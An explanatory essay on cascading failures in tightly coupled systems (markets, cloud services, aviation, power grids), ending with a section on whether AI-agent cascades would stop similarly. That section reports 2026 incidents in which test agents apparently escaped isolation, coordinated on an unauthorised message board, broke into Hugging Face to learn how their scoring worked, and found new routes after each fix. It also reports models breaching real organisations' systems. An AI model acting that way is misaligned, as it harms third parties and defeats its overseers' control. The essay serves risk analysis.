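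Perrow noticed a similar pattern at the start of 2000, when many people feared that old software would misread the date. Some cash machines, traffic lights and power plants failed, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". His theory suits single systems whose parts are rigidly connected, and those systems may be only loosely connected to one another. Conditions were favourable, however, because companies had spent years repairing their software and staff everywhere were watching for trouble.

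### Are markets loosely coupled?

The risk consultant Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall, who wrote *The Physics of Wall Street*, think modern financial markets are both complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear power plant. They argue this in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, although the markets' quick recovery in 2010 might suggest loose coupling. Clearfield later wrote a book on failures in such systems, *Meltdown* (2018), with András Tilcsik.

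The complexity comes from layers of software at exchanges, data suppliers and trading firms, much of it secret. The coupling comes partly from the speed of trading and partly from similarities between firms. Their models use similar inputs and assumptions, so the firms tend to react together. Many also have the same kinds of safety check, which can all stop trading at the same time.

Clearfield and Weatherall compare the market to a pile of sand onto which someone drops grains one at a time. Nearly all the grains stay where they land, but the pile slowly steepens until an ordinary grain sets off an avalanche. Physicists call this *self-organised criticality* because the system drifts, without outside adjustment, into a state where a small push can have a huge effect. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a British-based trader, of manipulating futures on the day of the Flash Crash.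 On the sandpile view, either his trading or the mutual fund's order could have set off the crash, so it is a mistake to ask which one caused it.

The comparison fits the fact that the market had absorbed similar orders before. But Clearfield and Weatherall offer no way to measure how steep the pile is, so their explanation is hard to test.

The evidence for tight coupling within markets is stronger. Min and Borch describe thirteen US stock exchanges and more than forty other trading venues, where programs monitor one another's orders. A change in futures prices near Chicago affects share prices in New Jersey within milliseconds. In *How to make money in microseconds*, published in the London Review of Books, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie quotes a market professional's remark that the five-second futures pause was "ample time" for traders to consider their positions. MacKenzie agrees that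 it was enough, but was troubled that nobody who replied online disputed the remark, even though five seconds is a short time for a person. He also warns that nobody has tested Perrow's theory very systematically, though Perrow cites a study of chemical plants that measured both complexity and coupling and supports the theory.

*What (If Anything) is Wrong with High-Frequency Trading?* is more reassuring, arguing that no flash crash had come close to breaking the financial system, because people knew the cause was faulty trading programs, not bad economic news. That explanation does not fit the 2010 crash well. MacKenzie reports in the London Review of Books that some traders feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about.

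Both sides can be partly right, because how tightly systems are coupled depends on how long a disruption lasts. Markets affect one another within milliseconds, but factories and shops do not change their plans because share prices fell for twenty minutes. If prices stay low for months, lenders and employers do react, as they did in the financial crisis of 2008. Loose coupling to the rest of the economy therefore limited the harm from the Flash Crash only because the fall was short, and it was short largely because engineers had designed a pause.

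### Speed, reach and reversibility

The word "coupling" lumps together three properties that can vary separately: how quickly an error spreads, how many kinds of system it reaches, and how reversible its effects are. Reversibility covers how far the effects can be undone, who can undo them, and what resources that would take.

| Case | Speed of spread | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Minutes | Futures, shares and currencies | High for prices, low for most bad trades |
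| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | 154 stocks, with most of the loss at one firm | Low: the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks |
| Hawaii alert | Seconds | People across one state, but no weapons | High for the false belief, none for the fear |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes | Airlines, hospitals, emergency phone lines and others, in many countries | High for computers and data, lower for cancelled operations |

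All four errors spread quickly, so speed does not explain why the damage stayed limited. It did make some losses larger, most obviously at Knight, which lost more than $10 million a minute. Speed was only part of Knight's problem. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, exchange officials noticed the strange trades and warned Knight that it was the source. Forty-five minutes was long enough to disconnect a computer, but Knight had no procedure for doing so. Speed can also help recovery, as it did when E-Mini futures regained their losses in 23 minutes.

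The CrowdStrike and Knight failures help separate the other two properties. CrowdStrike's error had by far the widest reach, so narrow reach cannot explain how it ended. The damage was limited mainly because, as the computing magazine Communications of the ACM put it, the data was still there, though nobody could get to it. Thousands of technicians in different organisations could repair their own machines without waiting for CrowdStrike.

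Knight could not undo most of its erroneous trades, but the damage stayed limited because the firm itself bore nearly all of it.

Reversibility also explains most of what happened in the other two cases. Buyers could push prices back up, and a second message could correct a false belief. In Hawaii, the alert's limited reach also mattered, because the worst consequence people have imagined is a war, and the alert could not directly start one.

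Reversibility is the best single explanation for the recoveries, and narrow reach explains the one case that reversibility does not. None of the four errors combined wide reach with irreversible damage, so they are weak evidence about how such an error would end. Selection may explain why the sample has no such error, since it would probably not have ended in a recovery.

### How failures pass between two networks

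Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009; final version in *Nature*, 2010) modelled mathematically how coupling between two networks changes the way they fail, in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. One of their examples is power stations and the computers that control them. In the simplest version, each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station's electricity. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

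A cascade then runs in rounds:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The power grid breaks into pieces. Stations outside the largest piece stop working, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers breaks up the control network. More computers lose contact with its largest piece, and their stations stop.
4. The grid breaks up further, and the failures pass back and forth until a round causes no new ones.

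Suppose each station or computer has an average of *k* randomly placed links within its own network. In a single network, a large group keeps working if more than 1/*k* of the members survive the initial failure. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/*k*. With an average of four links, the threshold rises from 25% to 61%.

Solving the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues for four links gives the share of members still working when the cascade ends:

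| Failed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually. The interdependent pair does only slightly worse at first, but one extra percentage point of initial damage takes it from 37% working to a complete collapse.

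The collapse is abrupt because failures make the system more fragile. In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) compare a cascade to a population in which each failure's "offspring" are the further failures it triggers. The cascade dies out if the average number of offspring is below one and grows if it is above one. In an epidemic this average falls because fewer people are left to infect, but in interdependent networks it rises because each loss leaves the survivors with fewer connections. A cascade can therefore continue at a steady, low level for many rounds and then suddenly destroy the whole system.

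*Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that an experiment with coupled layers of superconducting material confirmed the abrupt collapse seen in computer models. The experiment shows that the mathematics can describe a real physical system, but markets and hospitals may not behave the same way.

Weaker coupling between networks makes collapse gradual rather than sudden. Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, review simulations in which only some members of a network depend on the other network, for example because some computers have emergency power. The network collapsed abruptly when 80% of its members were dependent but declined gradually when 10% were. By contrast, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) finds that collapses become harder to anticipate as the number of fully coupled systems grows.

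### What small cascades reveal about large ones

Markets often produce small cascades. Research that Min and Borch cite suggests that US markets have an average of about fourteen small flash crashes per trading day, or roughly 3,500 a year. That record includes far more events than the four recoveries and looks far more reassuring.

If markets resemble interdependent networks, recovery from small failures offers limited reassurance about larger ones. Someone who had seen only the 10% and 20% failures in the table above would find little difference between a single network and an interdependent pair, and would probably expect the pair to survive a 39% failure in reasonable shape. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (2025) describes the same danger in infrastructure, where failures stay local until their number passes a threshold and then suddenly spread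 everywhere.

Chance adds a further problem. Dilmoney and colleagues studied networks exactly at the tipping point, where each failure at first triggers one more on average. If *n* members fail at the start, the chance of total collapse is

1 − Γ(1/3, *z*/3) / Γ(1/3), where *z* = *Cn*³/*N*\*.

*N*\* is proportional to the size of the network, and *C* measures how quickly the network becomes more fragile. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The version with two arguments includes only part of the integral that defines it. For small failures, doubling *n* roughly doubles the chance of collapse.

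Suppose a starting failure is large enough to make collapse 99% likely. By this formula, a failure one-twentieth that size leads to collapse only about 8% of the time. If four of these smaller failures struck the network, with full repairs in between, all four would die out 72% of the time. In that case, an observer would see four recoveries out of four in a system close to collapse.

Most systems are probably not that close to their threshold, and a network far from it would also produce four recoveries. The duration of cascades is more informative than the fact that they stopped. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, the average number of rounds rises steeply as the network nears its threshold, even while the network still survives every cascade. Regulators could therefore check whether small flash crashes are taking longer to end.

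A detailed model can sometimes locate the threshold directly. *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* tested a machine-learning model on failures that began at power plants, and the model's predictions matched the threshold well. That approach requires a map of which components depend on which, and nobody has such a map for world markets.

### Connections that carry help

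The model leaves out much of what happened in the four cases. It places links at random, gives every member exactly one partner and allows no repairs during the cascade. It also treats anything outside the largest connected group as useless, though a computer that has lost its network can still do some work. The model fits the CrowdStrike failure especially badly, because the crashes came from one shared file and did not pass back and forth.

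The most important omission is that connections can help stop a cascade. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, using a model of the Polish power grid with 2,383 nodes. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied how many had links to a communication network. In a version of Buldyrev's model, more links always made the cascade worse.

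They then simulated the flow of electricity. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may be hundreds of miles away and may overload in turn. A control centre used the communication network to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before they failed. In this more realistic model, more links made the grid safer, even when power failures could disable parts of the communication network. Links were harmful only in an extreme version, in which a communication failure immediately shut down the power equipment.

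These results, also from simulations, show that more coupling does not necessarily mean more danger. The effect depends on whether the links mainly spread failures or mainly provide help. The results do not show that grids are safe. Korkali and colleagues found that the grid on its own was much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model suggested.

During the Flash Crash, the same links between markets carried both the fall and the recovery. Trading between futures and shares spread the fall from Chicago to New York, and MacKenzie thinks that futures also led the recovery after the pause. Cliff and Northrop describe how some exchanges loosened the coupling by declaring "self-help" against others. This protected them from bad data, but it also separated markets that could have corrected one another's prices.

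CrowdStrike's failure was closer to the extreme version of the Polish model, because the error disabled the connection that would have carried the repair. According to Nolan's USENIX article, the internet company Akamai had a similar problem twenty years earlier and solved it with "crash rejection", a technique for handling a bad configuration file that makes a program crash.

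## What a wider set of failures shows

People usually group the four recoveries together because they ended well, so their outcomes are weak evidence of how such failures end in general. Other failures, some as harmless as the original four and others fatal, can add to that evidence.

### Thousands of crashes lasting under two seconds

The largest body of evidence that markets absorb errors comes from very small crashes. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices on several US exchanges between 2006 and 2011. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price dropped at least ten times before rising once. A spike was the same movement upwards.

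People could not have reacted in time to stop these events. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The later version of their study, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), argues that markets behave in a new way once humans can no longer intervene in real time.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate a quick recovery with one crash and one spike, each lasting 25 milliseconds, but many prices did not recover like that. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, followed the next 100 trades after each event. A quarter of the prices had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 such events in 100 heavily traded stocks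 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The first 50 to 100 trades largely determined whether a price returned to its old level.

The market kept working all the same, but this is weaker evidence of absorption than it looks, because the definition guarantees part of the result. It excludes crashes that continue for minutes, like the one on 6 May 2010, so the record cannot show how often a small crash grows into a large one. Henrichs and colleagues tried a limit of two seconds instead and found less than 12% more events. That suggests most of them are brief, but the longer limit would still miss rare ones that last much longer.

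Many of these events may not have been cascades either. Braun and colleagues found that in at least 60% of them, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. Henrichs and colleagues add that the events tend to happen when few orders are waiting, often just after the main trading session opens or closes. A market's recovery from one large order at a quiet moment does not show that it can stop programs from triggering one another.

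Johnson and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which programs do act together. In their model, *N* traders look at the last *m* price movements and choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small and there are fewer strategies than traders. Many traders therefore inadvertently use the same strategy. Typical price swings grow in proportion to *N* with this crowding, but only to the square root of *N* without it. A hundred times as many traders would make the swings a hundred times larger instead of ten times. If this is right, frequent tiny crashes are a symptom of crowding and offer little reassurance.

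They also noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and compared the events to hairline cracks that appear before a structure breaks. But the financial crisis could equally have caused the events, since Braun and colleagues found that large orders became more common during it.

### Two cloud companies in late 2025

Cloud companies run computing services that thousands of other businesses depend on, so one error can affect all of those businesses. On the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, Amazon Web Services' database service DynamoDB failed in Virginia. Programs find DynamoDB through a list of addresses, which Amazon updates automatically. Three copies of the updating program run independently so that one can take over if another fails.

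That night one copy fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that one and left no addresses. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand in just under three hours.

Other services took much longer to recover. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost contact with many of its servers and was overloaded when they all tried to reconnect at once. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers slowed incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and most services were working normally about fourteen hours after the trouble began. The redundancy meant to protect the address list had helped to delete it, much as some of the nuclear close calls that Sagan studied arose from safeguards.

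Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic to websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 that closely resembled CrowdStrike's. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems sent the file across the whole network, and the software that read it crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the file alternated.

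Unlike the crashed Windows machines, Cloudflare's servers could still receive a replacement file. Engineers sent out an earlier version, and most traffic was flowing after about three hours, with everything back to normal in just under six. The two companies made similar errors, but CrowdStrike's repair took days instead of hours, mainly because its customers had to reach each machine.

On 5 December Cloudflare failed again. Engineers made a change through a system that updated the whole network within seconds rather than gradually, and about 28% of the company's web traffic failed for 25 minutes. Cloudflare had put that system under review after the November outage but had not yet changed it. The company recovered quickly both times, which is good evidence of rebound but weaker evidence that companies learn from one failure in time to prevent the next.

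### The grounding of US flights in November 2026

At about 3:30 pm Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft flying between US airports. Officials could not quickly find the source, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. It lifted the order at 8:15 pm, after four and three-quarter hours, ending the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

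Later findings agree on where the trouble began but not on whose fault it was. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the network, was installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. A router directs data between parts of a network. Newsday's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) sets out three accounts of what went wrong:

- Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, which sent data round in a loop until it overwhelmed the network.
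- FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had told a House committee a day earlier that technicians first tried and failed to install the router in October. On 13 November a technician "forced it through" without knowing that the fibre line was faulty, and the flood of data spread over a backup copper line.
- L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the router's maker said the device had worked as the installer configured it. The FAA's early findings also pointed to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilized once L3Harris blocked both sites. The conclusion about who was to blame may change, because the Transportation Department has since asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground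 stop to Senators*, 2026).

The network was tightly coupled, and its backup line helped to spread the error. Stopping departures while controllers' information was unreliable limited the danger, and officials said that no lives were at risk. But the stoppage disrupted flights for days, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities and each late aircraft delayed the next.

#### How many flights were lost

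Published counts of the cancellations differ widely, mostly because they cover different flights and different hours.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Bedford | Scheduled flights that could not take off on Friday | About 12,000 |
| FAA | Cancelled flights, period not stated | 12,462 |
| FlightAware | Flights within, into or out of the US | 9,201 on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday, at least 1,956 by Sunday evening |
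| Cirium | US departures cancelled or not flown, by 8:30 am on Saturday | 3,262 |
| Cirium | Cancelled flights, early count for Sunday | Just over 1,300 |

FlightAware's counts for the three days add up to about 17,850, the total Lin (2026) reports in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*. Cirium's Saturday number, from Airways' *U.S. Flight Disruption Continues After FAA Lifts Ground Stop*, is about half of FlightAware's because it leaves out arrivals from abroad and stops early in the morning. The FAA's 12,462 is close to Bedford's number for Friday, so it probably covers Friday alone. If so, it includes about 3,000 flights that FlightAware did not count as cancelled that day, and neither organisation has explained the difference.

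Airlines cancelled nearly 18,000 flights over three days, most of them probably because of the ground stop. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation in its count. ABC News' *What to know about flights after the US nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives a normal cancellation rate of 3.4%. At that rate, airlines would have cancelled about 1,400 of Saturday's 41,000 flights anyway.

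#### What officials said about AI

People suspected AI because the FAA had expanded an AI-supported planning tool called SMART to the whole country on 10 November, three days earlier. The tool recommends routes to people, who decide whether to use them. Officials and the company that designed it said it had nothing to do with the ground stop, according to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026).

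Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was among those officials. But within days he said on television that an unnamed person in the technology industry had blamed AI for the recent outages, and that this made sense to him. Tangermann (2026), in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI*, notes that this contradicted Duffy. Mullin offered no evidence, and the December testimony pointed to the router.

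#### Which outages people notice

Three other outages made news in the same week, and all three systems recovered. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, reports that Microsoft's Outlook e-mail failed for about a business day because of three errors, United Airlines could not calculate aircraft weights for about an hour, and Chase's banking app froze for a couple of hours.

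A longer Microsoft outage in September had attracted much less attention. Whittaker does not know whether outages have become more common, and thinks one large failure makes people notice small ones. This is a problem for any list of famous failures, because a failure's fame depends partly on what else is in the news.

Duffy told senators that this incident would not happen again, and the FAA has changed more than 60 other routers to switch off the function that caused the flood. But in 2009 a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights. The FAA's network recovered from that error too, yet a similar one did far more damage 17 years later.

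### The Boeing 737 MAX

The clearest case of an automation failure that caused harm is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS program pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was angled too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

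The day before it crashed, the Lion Air aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew switched off the motor MCAS used and landed safely. Bloomberg reported that an off-duty pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told them what to do.

Arguments about luck usually rely on imagining that some detail had been different. Here the same aircraft actually flew twice with the same fault but different people in the cockpit, and the first flight recovered while the next ended in disaster. This is only one pair of flights, and other details also differed. But anyone who had seen only the first could have concluded that trained pilots reliably protect against this error.

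The first crew's report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor, and mechanics did not find the real fault overnight. As a result, the next crew did not know what the first had learned from the near miss.

After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. This was an alarming grade of the kind that nuclear regulators use, but the FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second crash.

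The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to push the nose down only once each time both indicated a problem. So this system also recovered, if recovery means only returning to normal operation.

### Two blackouts

Power grids are a harder test of absorption than websites, because so much else stops when they fail. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without anyone noticing. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, and the operators did not realise how serious the situation was. Just before 4:06 pm, another overloaded line disconnected. Within about seven minutes, roughly 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

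The operators had the time and means to stop the error from spreading, but they lacked the information they needed. The joint US and Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand, about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost, would have prevented the wider blackout.

Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week. Early news reports linked only a few deaths to the blackout. Years later, the researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City with the number expected for those days and estimated that the blackout had caused about 90 deaths there alone.

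The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was faster. At about 12:33 pm the voltage rose too high, and power plants began to disconnect automatically to protect their equipment. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them made it rise further. Nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about half a minute.

Engineers restarted the grid partly with electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission network was running again just after midnight, and Spain's by about 4 am. News reports linked about eight deaths to the blackout, from causes such as generator fumes, a candle fire and the failure of home breathing equipment. That number isn't directly comparable with the 90 in New York, which is a statistical estimate that includes deaths no reporter would have connected to a power cut.

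In both blackouts, automatic disconnection spread the failure and also made recovery possible. Each plant or line that disconnected put more strain on the rest, much as trading firms' safety pauses removed buyers during the Flash Crash. But disconnection protected the equipment, so engineers could switch it back on, though it didn't protect the people who depended on the electricity.

### Maersk and the server in Ghana

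At least one famous recovery depended on chance in a way that investigators can trace. On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and permanently scrambled their data. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. Because NotPetya was an attack rather than an error, it isn't evidence of how often mistakes happen, but it shows what recovery can depend on when the data is gone.

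The Danish shipping company Maersk lost nearly all its computers to malware. It had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which parts of a network. These synchronized their data with one another, so the company had relied on them as backups for each other. The malware wiped them all at once, except one in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

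Andy Greenberg, who reconstructed the attack for *Wired*, reports that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to England. Maersk then reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in around ten days. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk may have had fairly good odds of finding a surviving server somewhere, although nobody had planned on it. If each of 150 servers were offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was offline at any given moment. If each were offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance would be 14%, so more reliable servers would have made a survivor less likely. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have allowed the same recovery without relying on chance.

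### Why many small failures say little about the largest

Blackout sizes have a *heavy tail*, which means that very large blackouts are much more common than you would expect from the ordinary ones. A long record of small blackouts is therefore less reassuring than it would be if large ones were only slightly bigger.

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman examined 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002. The largest 59 each affected at least about 230,000 customers (homes or businesses with their own meters). The sizes of these 59 roughly followed a power law, in which the chance that a blackout is at least *x* times that threshold is *x*^(−1.3). The table compares this with a thin-tailed exponential curve that has the same average size.

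| Size compared with the threshold | Chance with a heavy tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 times | 12% | 30% |
| At least 10 times | 5% | 7% |
| At least 30 times | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| At least 100 times | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8 trillion |

At ten times the threshold, the two curves almost agree, and data from a few dozen blackouts would hardly distinguish them. At a hundred times the threshold, a blackout is rare under the heavy-tailed curve but practically impossible under the other. Under the heavy-tailed curve, the largest 1% of these blackouts account for about 35% of all the customers cut off, so a record that contains none of them greatly understates the average harm.

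The biggest blackout in that record affected 7.5 million customers. The next year, the blackout of August 2003 cut off 50 million people, or perhaps 20 million customers. On the heavy-tailed curve, about one in 330 large blackouts would be that big. The record has about three large blackouts a year, so the United States should expect one that size about once a century.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because Clauset and his colleagues gave the exponent a margin of error of 0.3 either way and had too few events to rule out other kinds of curve. Raising the exponent from 1.0 to 1.6 lengthens the expected wait from about 30 years to about 400.

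Tiny crashes in share prices may be an even poorer guide to large ones. Johnson and colleagues found that a power law fitted the sizes of events lasting more than a second, but stopped fitting once they included shorter ones. The shortest crashes, which are also the most common, seem to follow a different pattern, so nobody can extrapolate from a 25-millisecond crash to one like that of 6 May 2010.

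### What separates the recovered cases from the others

| Failure | Time to return to normal | Effect of stopping | Known deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | About 14 hours | Websites and apps went offline | None reported |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Just under 6 hours | Websites went offline | None reported |
| US flights, November 2026 | Under 5 hours for the network, days for airlines | Aircraft stayed on the ground | None reported |
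| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | About 20 months | An aircraft in flight could not stop | 346 |
| North American blackout, 2003 | Up to four days in the US, longer in Ontario | Millions lost power for cooling, transport and medical equipment | About 90 in New York City |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Under 16 hours | Nearly two whole countries lost power | About 8 |

Neither how fast a failure unfolded nor how widely it spread separates the harmless cases from the deadly ones. FirstEnergy's operators had more than an hour to act, and the faulty Lion Air sensor affected only one aircraft, yet both failures were deadly.

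Reversibility explains the outcomes better, as it did for the original four. The wider set also shows that a system can be easy to restart and still do irreversible harm to people who depend on it. The outcome depended most on whether the system could stop without endangering anyone's life. A stock exchange can pause and aircraft can wait on the ground, but an aircraft in flight and a patient's breathing equipment cannot safely stop.

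There are ten failures, counting the original four and leaving out Maersk because it was attacked. Three caused known deaths, and those are the same three in which stopping was dangerous. If the three deadly failures had been chosen at random from the ten, the chance of this match would be 1 in 120.

That number makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The explanation came after the outcomes were known, and with enough possible explanations, one will usually fit. CrowdStrike is also hard to classify, because its update interrupted services at hospitals, where stopping can be dangerous. Counting it with the dangerous cases changes the chance of a match this good to 1 in 30. The hospital study counted disrupted services, not deaths, so CrowdStrike may belong with the deadly failures too. New York's 90 deaths came to light only because researchers later looked for them.

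The ten failures are not a random sample either, and the deadly ones are famous largely because people died. The ten are a good reason to look first at systems that cannot stop safely, but they cannot show how often errors in such systems end in disaster. To measure how often, researchers would have to define a safe stop in advance, then apply the definition to a complete record of failures.

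## Whether a cascade driven by AI would stop in the same way

Knight Capital's router and CrowdStrike's faulty file each kept doing the same thing until somebody stopped them. Many companies now use *AI agents*, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as running commands or deleting files, with little human input. When one step fails, an agent often finds another way to do its task.

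Five conditions helped to end the four original failures:

1. People could identify the source and switch it off.
2. The source did not adapt to their efforts to stop it.
3. People could undo most of the effects.
4. They had time to act before the harm became much worse.
5. Their repair tools did not depend on what had failed.

Each of these conditions held at least partly in most of the four cases, but none held perfectly. Knight could not undo most of its trades, for example, and many crashed computers could not download CrowdStrike's corrected file. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about how well the conditions hold for AI.

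### Finding the source and switching it off

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to have no internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, later examined the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that OpenAI had not meant to be impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues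 about how the scoring worked.

The table shows how the two companies noticed and ended the attack. Most of the dates come from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the test but let the test continue |
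| 5 July | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
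| 20 July | OpenAI connected the two events, told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 29 July | OpenAI shut down one more version of the main model involved, which it had overlooked |

OpenAI was able to switch the agents off, and it blocked the test the day after the alert on 19 July. By then agents had been reaching the internet for twelve days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that the company missed or did not act on, much as Knight's staff overlooked 97 warning e-mails.

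The attack had largely died down before OpenAI knew about it. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped considerably by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the researchers identified, and the attack had revealed little about the scoring. Presumably nobody had chosen the length of those runs with an attack in mind, so this part of the ending looks more like luck than resilience. Hugging Face's staff deserve credit for the rest. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they detected the intrusion, closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in and rebuilt the affected machines.

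Some incidents go unnoticed. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which the models had broken into real organisations' systems. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the machines online. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

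Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a case at the UK AI Security Institute, where the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Even when people identify which program is responsible, they may not learn why it misbehaved. CrowdStrike's engineers traced their failure to one missing value and fixed it. In one of the four incidents involving Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 dismissed signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic investigated why, but could not identify a single root cause. METR has called for outside investigators to trace such behaviour back to particular stages of training, and The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

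### When the source adapts

A faulty file stops spreading once its maker withdraws it, but OpenAI's agents found ways around the company's fixes. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI closed the routes the agents had been using and removed the credential they shared. By 8 July the agents had found another route to the internet and another way to leave one another messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

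Layered defences are less dependable against an agent that keeps trying different approaches. Barriers that together let through only one error in a thousand will almost certainly stop a single error. But if an agent makes a thousand different attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, and many real attempts fail for the same reason. Persistence still clearly mattered in July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but the rest were enough to get them in.

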